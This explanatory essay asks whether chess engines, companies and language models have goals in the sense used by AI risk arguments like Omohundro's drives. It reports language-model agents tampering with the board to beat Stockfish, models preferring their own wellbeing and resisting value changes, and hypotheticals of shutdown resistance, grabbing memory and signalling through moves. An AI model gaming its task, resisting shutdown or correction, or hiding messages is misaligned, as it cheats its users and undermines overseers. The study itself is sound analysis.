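Finally, an engine would have to gain something by staying on to have a reason to resist being switched off. Its search can look far ahead within a game, as the 30 half-moves of Plaskett's puzzle show, but it never goes past the end of the game. Omohundro's robot would miss all its future games if someone unplugged it tonight. AlphaZero's scores cover only the current game, so a shutdown after that game would not affect them.

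A shutdown during a game could make a difference to the score if a programmer added the switch to the engine's model, along with a move that blocks it. Suppose the program's expected score is 0.4, there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off, and an abandoned game counts as a loss. Its expected score is then

0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.26,

so blocking the switch is worth 0.14. If an abandoned game counts as a draw instead, a program with an expected score of −0.6 would do better if someone switched it off. It would have a reason to press the switch itself whenever it was losing badly.

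Being forced to resign is similar to being shut down during a game. In the match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, the experimenters made each program resign when its position looked hopeless, which for AlphaZero meant an estimated 5% chance of winning. Neither program's search included resignation, so neither could plan to avoid it, whereas an agent determined to win might play on and hope for a mistake.

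Omohundro was talking about "sufficiently powerful" systems that can predict how their actions will affect the world, so an ordinary chess engine doesn't refute his lecture. But the engine shows that a machine can plan better than any human in one domain without meeting those conditions. The 2016 post is harder to defend, because it extends the argument to any system that is trying to accomplish something, including committees and bacteria. By that standard, an engine should protect itself too, unless we deny that it is trying to accomplish anything. But its designers didn't need to take special care to keep it from resisting shutdown.

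### What an engine shares with an advanced agent

Chess engines can plan and recover from setbacks, which are among the abilities that make people worry about advanced AI. If the opponent plays an unexpected move, the engine searches again from the new position and may change its plan completely.

We can also predict the result of an engine's play without being able to predict its moves. Anyone who could always predict Stockfish's moves could play as well as Stockfish, yet a beginner can be almost certain that Stockfish will beat them. This is why it is so useful to think of the engine as wanting to win, just as Dennett's programmer found it useful to describe a rival program as wanting to get its queen out early.

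Even within a game, assuming that a chess program wants to win can lead to wrong predictions. Suppose a program could set a trap that scores −1 if the opponent sees it and +9 if not. A beginner would miss it nine times out of ten, so the trap is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 1, or 8, on average. Minimax assumes the best reply and rates the trap at −1, so the program chooses a knight move that guarantees +0.5 instead. A person trying to beat a beginner would set the trap. The program will probably win anyway, but it doesn't consider the opponent's skill when choosing its moves.

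Its skill is also very narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, even though the same learning method works for both games. The book suggests that the network's structure may contain some element of general learning, but each game still needs its own trained network.

### Why does it lack the rest?

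*Chess bots do not have goals* lists other things we might expect from something trying to win. The bot doesn't object when its opponent makes an illegal move, make illegal moves itself, try to frustrate human opponents, or look for more games to win. The post adds that the bot has no way to tell that successive positions come from the same game. This is not quite right for AlphaZero, whose network receives the recent positions, but those contain no information about its opponent or other games.

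The author accepts that "trying to win" explains the program's choices among legal moves very well. But many utility functions rank legal moves the same way while differing on everything else, and only a few of them would look like trying to win in the real world. Training on chess does not favour those few. Any part of the network that modelled the real world would leave less capacity for chess, so training would tend to remove it. The author therefore reserves the word "goal" for cases where a simple description also predicts what the system does in the wider world.

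A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed in the discussion below the post. They argued that chess systems do pursue goals, and are safe because they are not very general and have few possible outputs. We can list every possible chess move in advance and confirm that none of them will kill anyone. A general system has too many possible outputs, in too many settings, for us to do the same.

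The author replied that the narrowness of the training mattered more than the number of outputs. A language model can write almost anything, but the author would expect one trained to play chess to become good at chess without acquiring any desire to win. Another participant emphasised what a system learns about. AlphaGo's training covered only Go, whereas language models learn from huge amounts of text about people and the world.

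The two explanations make different predictions about an engine with more outputs. Suppose a programmer gave AlphaZero an extra action that disabled the computer's off switch and left the chess position unchanged. AlphaZero would not choose it for its effect on the switch, because its model does not represent that effect. The small number of outputs is therefore not the only thing that keeps the engine safe.

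Suppose instead that a system understood the world well, cared about it, and could only make chess moves. Its outputs would still be limited, but they might not be completely harmless. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, there are around 10⁵⁹ ways to choose 40 moves in a row. A system that understood its audience could send messages through its choice of moves, or lose on purpose to keep a human opponent interested. Checking that no single move is dangerous would not rule this out. The MIRI argument works for real engines partly because they lack this understanding.

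Some of the disagreement is about the word "goal". The author uses it for behaviour that continues outside the game, and the staff member uses it for steady pursuit of a result within the system's domain. Real engines have goals only in the second sense. The staff member said MIRI had used chess only to show that AI can outperform people at a mental task and can pursue one result through a long game. We can't infer from either fact whether training on a wider range of tasks would produce a goal that extends to the whole world. The author thinks this is the step that arguments about AI risk need to justify.

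The author also suspected that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others believed that enough optimisation would make even a chess bot dangerous. The staff member had never heard anyone express that belief. Omohundro came close to it in his lecture when he warned that even chess robots could be harmful, but he assumed a robot that understood much more than chess.

### Could tree search learn to take memory from other programs?

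In a separate forum argument, one participant pointed out that nobody had seen a superhuman chess program shut down other programs on the same computer to get more resources. Another replied that a tree search could never arrive at such a strategy. A third disagreed and described how AlphaZero might do it by accident:

1. The search considers so many continuations that the computer runs out of memory.
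2. The operating system closes a program to free some memory, and it happens to close a different one.
3. The search can now use that memory to examine more positions, so its evaluations improve and it wins more often.
4. Training reinforces the habit of searching widely early in the game, which is what used up the memory.

The program would never represent the other programs or learn that they existed. The participant compared this to an evolved tic-tac-toe program that learned to make the board so large that its rivals crashed.

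The story works only if programmers forget to limit the search's memory and the operating system closes the right program. Its author also acknowledged that AlphaZero's network might not detect the benefit, which could look like random variation in the value estimates. The story is more plausible for a program in which the network directly controls how the search expands.

AlphaZero's actual training makes it even less likely. Silver and colleagues fixed the search at 800 simulations per move, so extra memory would not have let the program search more.

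Another participant replied that the danger depended on practical details that general theories of goals tend to leave out, and that a programmer could fix the problem with a simple memory limit. That is true, but the story still shows that a program can have harmful effects outside its world model if those effects improve its results in training. The program would acquire this behaviour as a habit, without planning it. If the operating system began to close the chess program instead, the program could not predict this and switch to another method.

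### Language models that play chess

Unlike a chess program, a language-model agent can often act on the computer as well as on the board. When researchers told such agents to beat Stockfish, some tampered with the game instead of outplaying the engine.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) question how the researchers counted these cases. The researchers included unexpected moves in their definition of a hack because an agent might be trying to confuse Stockfish, but an unexpected move could simply be a bad one. Summerfield and colleagues accept the result for OpenAI's o3, which tried to alter the board in 74% of its games. DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%.

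They also object more broadly to tests of whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. Many of these tests give a model a goal, put it under pressure, and provide an unethical way to achieve the goal. If the model takes it, the researchers can't easily tell whether it has a goal of its own or is just following instructions. In the chess tests, the agents tampered more when told they couldn't win by normal play, which a model might reasonably take as a hint. A useful comparison would give the same agents the same access but ask them only to play a good game, or tell them clearly that altering the board is against the rules.

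The tampering shows that some agents can find ways to win that no ordinary engine could consider. In this respect, a language model that loses to Stockfish is more like Omohundro's robot than Stockfish is. But the agents were trying to win a single game, as instructed. To find out whether they would also protect themselves to keep playing, researchers would need to test how they respond to being switched off.

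## Does a company maximise its share price?

The share price influences many of a public company's decisions, but we can predict a chess program's moves much better by assuming it tries to win than we can predict a company's decisions by assuming it maximises its share price. Directors disagree, shareholders sometimes want things that lower the price, and managers have interests of their own. Some of the behaviour that makes companies look most like advanced agents, such as fighting off a takeover, is often the opposite of what a share-price maximiser would do.

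*Minds Making Minds* (2011), a set of slides from Omohundro's company Self-Aware Systems, presents his drives as theorems and applies them to humans, animals, corporations and political groups as well as machines. Companies are a good test because, unlike the chess engine, the people who run them know that others could buy or close the company, and they can do something about it.

### Why economists treat firms as maximisers

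Economists usually assume that firms maximise profit. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, with less weight on distant or risky ones. If investors judge correctly, the plan with the most valuable stream of profits also produces the highest share price. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) points out that most economic models also assume firms have full knowledge of their technology and of prices.

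No real manager has that knowledge, but Friedman (1953) argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that this doesn't matter. Expert billiard players don't solve equations before a shot, but we can predict their shots well by supposing that they do. Friedman thought we should likewise judge the assumption that firms maximise returns by how well it predicts what they do. This is the thin sense of having a utility function, which only requires the firm to act as if it were maximising something.

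Friedman saw little value in asking executives how they make decisions. He compared it to testing theories of longevity by asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long. He also criticised a writer who claimed that businesses have an "irresistible tendency" to base prices on average costs, but allowed them to charge less when competition was fierce and more when demand was strong. Friedman asked what evidence could contradict this claim. The same question applies to the claim that firms maximise, if its defenders can always change what the firm is supposed to maximise.

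Friedman expected the assumption to work partly because firms that strayed far from maximising would go out of business. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had already worked out what such selection could achieve. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving tomorrow, even though none of the travellers planned their route.

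But selection of this kind rewards any firm that makes a profit, even if it could have made more. If every firm in a market performs poorly, the best of them can still survive. Some firms also survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company's survival for a hundred years is therefore weak evidence of good judgement unless we know how many companies started out.

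Alchian also denied that "maximise profit" guides a firm's choices when the future is uncertain. One project might earn $10 million for certain, while another has an even chance of earning $30 million or losing $6 million. The second earns more on average, $12 million, but it could ruin a small firm. Preferring more profit to less does not settle the choice, though a utility function would. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation both say Alchian's paper supports their view. The defenders can use it to predict which firms will survive, but it gives little reason to think the survivors maximise anything.

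### Good enough profits

In the 1950s, Herbert Simon proposed that people and firms "satisfice", meaning that they look for an option that is good enough and then stop. Suppose a company accepts the first project it sees that returns at least 10% a year, and its analysts plan to present projects that return 7%, 12% and 18%, in that order. The company takes the 12% project and never considers the 18% one, which it would have taken if the analysts had presented it first.

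A defender of maximisation can reply that searching costs money, so stopping at 12% may be the most profitable choice. Simon answered that to work out when to stop, the company would need to know a great deal about projects it hadn't found yet, and that this calculation is costly too. The two models also predict different behaviour, since a satisficing company stops looking for savings when profits are comfortably above its target and starts again when they fall short, while a maximiser looks for savings whenever they are worth the effort.

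In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March went further and described the firm as a coalition. The sales department wants full warehouses so that customers don't have to wait, and the finance department wants empty ones because stock ties up money. Cyert and March thought that firms seldom weigh such goals against each other in a single calculation. They deal with whichever problem is pressing, so a firm may run down its stock in spring after finance complains and build it up in autumn after sales complains. We could describe the forcing out of Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs in 1985 as a decision by the company or as the result of a struggle among its senior managers. The second description gives a better idea of how it might have gone differently.

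### Three directors and three plans

A company can lack a consistent ranking of its options even if everyone in charge wants the highest share price. Suppose three directors have to choose between building a factory, buying a rival and cutting costs. Each director has forecast the share price under each plan.

| Director | Build a factory | Buy a rival | Cut costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 130 | 120 | 110 |
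| Ben | 100 | 130 | 115 |
| Chloe | 115 | 110 | 120 |
| Average | 115 | 120 | 115 |

Ana and Chloe prefer the factory to buying the rival. Ana and Ben prefer buying the rival to cutting costs. Ben and Chloe prefer cutting costs to the factory. Each director's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences are circular, so no utility function over the three plans can represent them. If the board votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore choose the result. A board that paid a fee each time it changed its mind could also lose money indefinitely, like any agent with circular preferences.

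The board could avoid the circle by averaging the forecasts, which favours buying the rival. This works because the directors share a goal and can express their disagreement in a common unit. If they wanted different things, they would first have to agree how to compare them. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, any method that uses only individual rankings and always produces a consistent group ranking must always follow one person's preferences, sometimes ignore a unanimous preference, or sometimes let a third option affect how two others are ranked.

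Similar problems arise with beliefs. Suppose the board should build the factory only if demand is growing and loans are cheap. Ana believes both, Ben believes only that demand is growing, and Chloe believes only that loans are cheap. A majority accepts each condition, yet a majority also opposes the factory.

Christian List and Philip Pettit used cases like this in *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that some groups are agents. On their account, an agent has goals, represents its environment, and can act on both in a reasonably consistent way. The board can meet this standard if it votes only on the two conditions and accepts whatever follows. It would then build the factory, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. List and Pettit take talk of group agents literally because a group's judgement can differ from that of most of its members. But a procedure that makes a company consistent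 doesn't determine its goal, which could be a high share price, survival or the relief of poverty.

### What shareholders want

In 1970 Friedman argued that executives should do what the owners want, which would generally be to make as much money as possible within the rules of society. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Hart and Zingales accept that executives should serve shareholders but deny that shareholders care only about money.

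Suppose a company can earn $100 million cleanly, or $150 million by a process that does $60 million of damage to other people. A shareholder who gives that damage a weight of λ, between 0 and 1, votes for the clean process if

100 > 150 − 60λ,

which means that λ has to be more than 5/6. If the damage were $50 million or less, no value of λ would be high enough. This is why shareholders can agree that a company should maximise its value and leave charity to them, since a company's donation does no more good than their own. They are likely to disagree when the company can prevent harm more cheaply than anyone could repair it afterwards.

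Shareholders may disagree for other reasons too. A General Motors shareholder who buys its cars may want lower prices, and one who works there may want higher wages. Someone who owns shares in several competing companies would gain if those companies competed less. All shareholders would agree on maximising market value if each firm were too small to affect prices and people could hedge against every possible risk, but no real economy is like this.

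Shareholders might even vote to close a profitable company. Suppose a company can make 100 units at $6 each by a dirty process or $8 each by a clean one, and the dirty process does $250 of damage. At a market price of $10, going clean reduces profit from $400 to $200, so shareholders vote for it if they weigh each dollar of damage as more than 80 cents of profit. At a price of $7, the clean process would lose money, so the only clean choice is to shut down, which gives up $100 of profit. Shareholders vote for that if they weigh each dollar of damage as more than 40 cents of profit. Hart and Zingales add that managers and workers may care more about keeping the company open.

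A takeover can make a company switch to a dirty process even if most shareholders would vote against it. Suppose the company is worth $100 million if it stays clean and $150 million if it doesn't. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 million for all the shares and announces that, if the bid succeeds, anyone who hasn't sold will get a price based on $110 million. Each shareholder is better off selling whether the bid succeeds or fails, and no single sale is likely to decide the outcome. The bidder then switches to the dirty process and makes $30 million. The reverse doesn't happen, because someone who bought a dirty company for $150 million and cleaned it up would lose $50 million. Hart and Zingales call this pressure "amoral drift", but think it has weakened because American law now makes such two-price offers difficult and companies have defences that effectively force a vote.

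A later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, reports that shareholders have sometimes pressed companies to take actions that may reduce market value. Executives can have similar motives. In a 2019 talk with the same title as the 2017 paper, Zingales quoted Ed Stack, who ran the retailer Dick's Sporting Goods, as saying of its decision about gun sales, "I don't really care what the financial implication is".

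### Would a share-price maximiser accept a takeover?

Suppose a company's shares trade at 100, and a larger company offers 130 in cash for each share. The larger company plans to absorb the business, so the smaller one will no longer exist. A paperclip maximiser would usually resist being destroyed, because fewer paperclips would be made without it. But a company that existed only to maximise its share price should normally accept the offer, because its shareholders can collect their 130 whether or not the company survives.

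It could still have good reasons to refuse. If it sees a 60% chance that refusing will bring a bid of 160, and expects the price to return to 100 otherwise, refusing is worth

0.6 × 160 + 0.4 × 100 = 136,

which is more than 130. If the chance is only 40%, refusing is worth 124, and it should accept.

Many managers resist takeovers, and companies have defences against them. A "poison pill" lets existing shareholders buy new shares cheaply if a bidder acquires too many, and a "staggered" board lets shareholders replace only some of the directors each year. Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the standard explanation for such conflicts between managers and shareholders in 1976. A manager who owns a small part of a company bears only a small part of the cost of decisions that hurt it. Suppose the company in the example is worth $1 billion, and its chief executive owns 1% of the shares and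 has a job worth another $10 million in future pay. The bid would bring shareholders $300 million, but the chief executive would gain $3 million on the shares and lose $10 million in pay. With 5% of the shares, the chief executive would gain $15 million and have reason to accept.

This explanation also predicts that managers will resist takeovers less if they own more shares or will receive a large payment when they leave. A drive for self-preservation in the company itself would not depend on either. Jensen and Meckling thought it a mistake to treat firms as people with intentions. They saw a firm as a web of contracts among people with conflicting aims, and thought it behaved more like a market than a person. List and Pettit's example of the board shows that this view is too sweeping, but contracts are still useful for explaining how companies respond to takeovers.

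A single refusal of a takeover bid is hard to interpret. Yahoo's shares had been trading at about $19 when it turned down $31 a share from Microsoft in 2008, and within a year they were worth less than half the offer. In 2010 the gas supplier Airgas turned down $70 a share from Air Products, and five years later it agreed to sell itself to another company for $143 a share. Both boards said the offer was too low, and a board trying to maximise the share price might have said the same.

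### Maximising the price that investors see

A company can raise its share price by becoming more valuable or by making investors think it has. Suppose it is about to miss its quarterly profit target by $2 million. Postponing some maintenance would save $2 million now but cost $3 million next year. If investors would react to a missed target by cutting the company's market value by $50 million, a company maximising its short-term share price would postpone the work, whereas one maximising its underlying value would do the maintenance and wait for investors to correct their mistake.

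Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed financial executives at 401 companies and interviewed others for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*. They asked what each executive's company might do, within accounting rules, if it seemed likely near the end of a quarter to miss an earnings target.

| Possible action | Share of executives who agreed |
|---|---|
| Cut spending on things like research, advertising or maintenance | 79.9% |
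| Delay a new project, at a small cost in value | 55.3% |
| Record revenue now instead of next quarter, if the rules allow either | 40.4% |
| Give customers incentives to buy more this quarter | 39.1% |
| Change accounting assumptions | 7.9% |

In answer to another question, 78% said they would give up some economic value to make earnings smoother. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006), by the same researchers, concluded that companies trying to meet earnings targets had destroyed more value than the high-profile frauds of the time.

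We would expect these answers from companies that maximise the quoted price, and 82.2% of executives agreed that meeting targets helped to maintain or raise it. But 77.4% also cited managers' reputations outside the company. One executive said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Most executives thought they were making the right choice, because investors punish even small misses severely. If a low share price makes it harder to raise money, protecting the price may sometimes protect the business too.

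The survey included 46 private companies, which have no quoted share price. Only 39.1% of their executives gave the share price as a reason for meeting targets, but 86.4% would cut spending to meet a target, slightly more than at public companies. They were much more concerned about breaking the terms of their loans. Similar behaviour can therefore have different causes, so seeing public companies cut their research budgets is not enough to show that the share price is the cause.

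Only about one in ten of the executives Graham and colleagues approached took part, and people don't always do what they say they would. Friedman would have objected to asking them at all. Still, executives had little reason to exaggerate their willingness to sacrifice value.

### Measuring the profit that firms give up

A test that Friedman could accept would use what firms do. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, describes one that requires only prices and quantities. Let y be a list of everything a firm produces and uses in a year, with outputs positive and inputs negative, and let p be the list of their prices. If the firm maximises profit every year and its technology doesn't change, then for any two years t and s,

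pₜ · yₜ ≥ pₜ · yₛ.

The left side is the profit the firm made in year t. The right side is the profit it would have made at year t's prices by following its plan from year s.

Suppose a firm makes 100 units with 120 hours of labour in its first year, and 80 units with 60 hours in its second. In the first year, units sold for $10 and labour cost $5 an hour, so the firm's profit was $1,000 − $600, or $400. At the same prices, the second year's plan would have earned $800 − $300, or $500. The firm fails the test because it could have earned 25% more in the first year.

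Varian thinks that how far a firm falls short of maximising profit matters more than whether it falls short, since nobody expects firms to maximise exactly. He suggests 5% as a reasonable limit for calling a firm "more-or-less" an optimiser. A firm can fail this test because utility here depends only on profit, not on whole histories.

Featherstone, Moghnieh and Goodwin (1995), in *Farm-level nonparametric analysis of cost-minimization and profit-maximization behavior*, applied the test to 289 Kansas farms over 18 years. Every farm failed, and the average forgone profit was 40%. Comparing each year only with earlier ones allows for the fact that farmers couldn't use methods that hadn't been invented yet, but 276 farms still failed, and the average forgone profit was 25.6%. The farms came closer to minimising the cost of what they produced. On average, they could have saved 11% of their costs,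 and 118 of them could have saved less than 10%.

Tauer (1994), in *Do New York Dairy Farmers Maximize Profits?*, found something similar for 49 dairy farms. In 36.9% of comparisons with an earlier year, the earlier plan would have been more profitable. Weather may explain some of these failures. A farmer who plants sensibly before a drought gets a poor harvest, and the test treats that harvest as though the farmer had chosen it.

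Chambers and Rehbeck (2024), in *Testing Profit Maximization in the U.S. Cement Industry*, had data only for the whole industry, so they calculated the smallest amount of lost profit consistent with the data under any division of output among firms. For 1993 to 1998, this was $755.1 million in 1996 dollars. The data are consistent with profit maximisation if technology could improve and firms could run at a loss, but they consider this unrealistic because cement kilns changed little in those years and loss-making firms would probably have closed.

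Their test assumes that firms take prices as given. A few large producers can raise the price of cement by making less of it, so firms that maximise profit this way could fail the test. The researchers chose cement because economists already suspected the industry wasn't competitive. The farms are a cleaner test, since no single farm can move the price of wheat or milk, but they have no share price to maximise. This evidence therefore counts against exact profit maximisation in general, but is less informative about large public companies.

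### Does the share price explain what companies do?

Companies have many of the traits that people expect from advanced AI. They plan years ahead, model their customers and rivals, and change their plans when a regulator or competitor blocks them. They can also keep operating after all their employees have been replaced. By Ngo's list of features, a large company would score well on planning and scale but less well on coherence.

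Aiming for a high share price gives a company reason to use its resources efficiently, but not always to gather more. If a company has $100 million to spare and can earn only 4% on it, while shareholders could earn 8% elsewhere at the same risk, it should give them the money. Jensen argued in 1986 that managers often keep such cash because running a larger company brings them more power and pay.

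Companies also protect their goals, but often the goal they protect is not a high share price. Hart and Zingales describe how founders can use special shares to keep control after selling most of the company, as at Google and Facebook. A founder can also give a large block of shares to a foundation with a like-minded board, as at the brewer Carlsberg. Both arrangements can preserve what the founder cares about when other investors would prefer more profit.

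Omohundro's theorems assume a single mind with one utility function, separate from its environment. A company relies for its thinking on people who have their own finances, careers and opinions, and who can leave. Even according to the slides, full rationality requires too many resources for real systems. So companies don't refute the argument for a machine whose parts all serve one goal, and their takeover defences don't confirm it. To predict whether a company will fight a bid, it helps to know how many shares its executives own and what they will receive if they lose their jobs.

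## Do language models have utility functions, and do they act on them?

Many language models choose between described outcomes consistently enough for a utility function to predict most of their answers. There is much less evidence that they work harder for the outcomes they choose. Language-model agents often pursue the tasks people give them, sometimes too far, but what they pursue changes with the instructions.

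A language model can answer thousands of questions about its preferences in an afternoon, so it is easy to test whether it has a utility function in the thin sense, meaning one that describes its choices. It is harder to find out whether the same function describes anything else the model does.

### Fitting a utility function to answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked the model which outcome in each pair it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders, because models often favour an option for its position. A model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time, so the method treats it as indifferent between the two.

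A model's answers to the same question can vary, so the researchers used a method named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The model behaves as if it drew one number from each curve and chose the outcome with the higher number. The probability that it chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

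where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z.

Suppose the parrot has a mean utility of 1, a goldfish has a mean of 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.18. The gap between the means is 0.6, and the variances add up to 0.36, whose square root is also 0.6, so the model should choose the parrot with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If the gap were twice as large, the probability would be Φ(2), or 98%. A computer adjusts all the means and variances until the formula matches the observed choices as closely as possible. The researchers then check whether the formula also predicts choices they left out of the fitting.

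Mazeika and colleagues found that a fitted utility function predicted choices more accurately for more capable models. They also looked for loops among sets of three outcomes, where a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing by coin flip would produce a loop in a quarter of these sets, since two of the eight possible results are loops. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. The variety of the outcomes helped keep it low, because few of them would have been close rivals.

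The researchers then added gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In larger models, a gamble's fitted utility was generally closer to its expected utility. In two-step stories, larger models also tended to value a situation according to how likely it was to lead to a good ending, as we would expect if they valued it instrumentally. This effect disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.

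Some of the preferences were disturbing. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted curves of the form

U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives saved. Suppose a is 1 for two countries, and b is 2.3 higher for the first. One life there is then worth ten in the second, because ln(10) is 2.3. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives came out equal to one Japanese life. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were generally more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. An agent that wanted to protect its goals would share this aversion, but Mazeika and colleagues point out that the result doesn't show models actively resisting changes to their values.

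They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. But a model that names a painting is still answering a question about preferences, and it doesn't have to do anything to save the painting.

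### Do the preferences stay consistent?

Three studies from 2026 raise further doubts about this apparent coherence. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) started from the idea that anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. For instance, a model that would rather see a government free some political prisoners than see a new park open should also prefer freeing all of them to opening the park.

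The researchers built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement ordered from least to most attractive. They asked models to choose between every version and each of the same 30 outside statements, 20 times per pair. A model should choose a more attractive version over a given outside statement at least as often as a less attractive one. On average, models did this across all seven versions for 59.5% of the pairings of a ladder with an outside statement. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1%, and a version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text did worst, at 10.1%.

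The models could tell which versions were better, choosing the better one in 97.3% of direct comparisons between two versions from the same ladder. The test is also strict, because a curve fails if it dips even slightly at one step. If each of the six steps had an independent 92% chance of not going down, only about 61% of curves would pass. Completely flat curves do pass, however, which may have helped Opus 4.6, whose choices changed little from one version to the next.

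A looser test gave a more favourable result. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a formula that predicted the model's choices from a statement's position on its ladder. They then tested the formula on pairs of new trials, one in which the model had chosen the ladder statement and one in which it hadn't. The formula gave the first trial a higher probability of that choice in 91.8% of pairs, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the positions. The models were therefore responding to the improvements, but not reliably enough to keep all seven versions in order.

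Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that models were much more consistent when the choices were about money. They offered twelve models pairs of investments, each with an expected return and a measure of risk. When one investment had both a higher return and lower risk, every model always preferred it. On a transitivity scale where 1 means no loops, eleven models scored at least 0.957 and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

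They described each model's preferences with the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is now the expected return, σ is the standard deviation (a measure of risk) and β is the model's dislike of risk. The estimates of β ran from 0.0031 for one of the Qwen 3 models to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. Suppose a safe investment has a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one has 12% and 40%. With the lower β, the safe investment is worth 4.6 and the risky one 6.6. With the higher β, they are worth 3.6 and −7.9. Two people who delegated the same decision to these two models would therefore end up with different investments.

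The models did badly on two other tests. When offered two identical investments, most models strongly favoured one label over the other, which costs nothing because the investments are the same. More seriously, adding a clearly worse third option changed the relative odds of choosing the first two. If a model picks one investment 75% of the time and another 25%, and a bad third option then takes 4% of the choices, the first two should get 72% and 24%, keeping their odds at three to one. No model came close to passing this test consistently. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences isn't, which matters most when two options are nearly tied.

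Moral choices gave the worst results. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs violated different principles, such as loyalty or not causing physical harm. Each model faced six groups of wrongs in two presentation orders, making 60 sets of choices. The model followed a single ranking more often than not in 60% of the sets, but at least 90% of the time in only 13% of them. Presenting the same pairs in the reverse order changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 cases.

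Averaging can hide this instability. In the invented example below, a model judges three wrongs in two presentation orders.

| Judgement | First order | Reverse order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B is worse than C | 60% | 44% | 52% |
| C is worse than A | 60% | 10% | 35% |

In the first order, the model usually judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, which is a loop. In the reverse order, it usually makes the opposite judgment on each pair, which gives the reverse loop. But averaging the two orders gives a consistent ranking, with A worst, then B, then C. Wasson and colleagues found something similar when they averaged all of each model's answers. Four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the model's individual sets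 of answers.

This is a problem for Mazeika and colleagues and for Buchanan and Foster, because both groups combined answers from the two orders before checking for loops. The resulting utilities may still predict how a model will choose on average. But people normally ask a model a single question with a particular wording, and the utilities are less reliable for predicting its answer to that.

Across the studies, models are most consistent when one option is clearly better. Ajayi and colleagues found the fewest reversals on questions about life and species, and many more on religion and personal freedom, where people also disagree. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more coherent, but in Ajayi and colleagues' tests the middle-sized version of GPT-5.4 was more consistent than the largest, both with and without reasoning. Hägele and colleagues' Hot Mess study also found no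 simple relationship between a model's size and the consistency of its errors. Reasoning before answering made all three versions of GPT-5.4 more consistent, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%. Wasson and colleagues tested models without reasoning, so the models might have done better with it.

### Does a model work harder for what it prefers?

We might expect a person who would much rather save a thousand lives than one to try harder in a contest when the prize is saving a thousand. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, also try harder for outcomes they strongly prefer.

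They first used the Thurstonian method to fit utilities for each model. The outcomes involved saving people of different religions or nationalities, saving animals of different species, or introducing various policies. The utilities predicted the model's answer 94.4% of the time on choices left out of the fitting. The utilities also passed a basic check, since saving more members of the same group almost always had a higher utility.

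The models then entered writing contests. They wrote essays, grant proposal summaries or reports on technical failures, or translated passages from Chinese. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. Each model did each task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two versions without knowing which outcome each was written for.

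More than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in a tie. Among the rest, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is consistent with chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task type showed a reliable improvement.

Three further experiments showed that the quality of the work could change.

| What the researchers compared | How often the first version won |
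|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong urging to do well or no urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

In the urging experiment, the prize on both sides was healthcare at a children's hospital. Urging reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, but a model can follow an instruction like this without wanting anything. Urging also added about 17 words to the average essay, whereas a preferred outcome added less than one. The judges tended to favour longer work, so part of the improvement may come from the models learning what a contest entry should look like.

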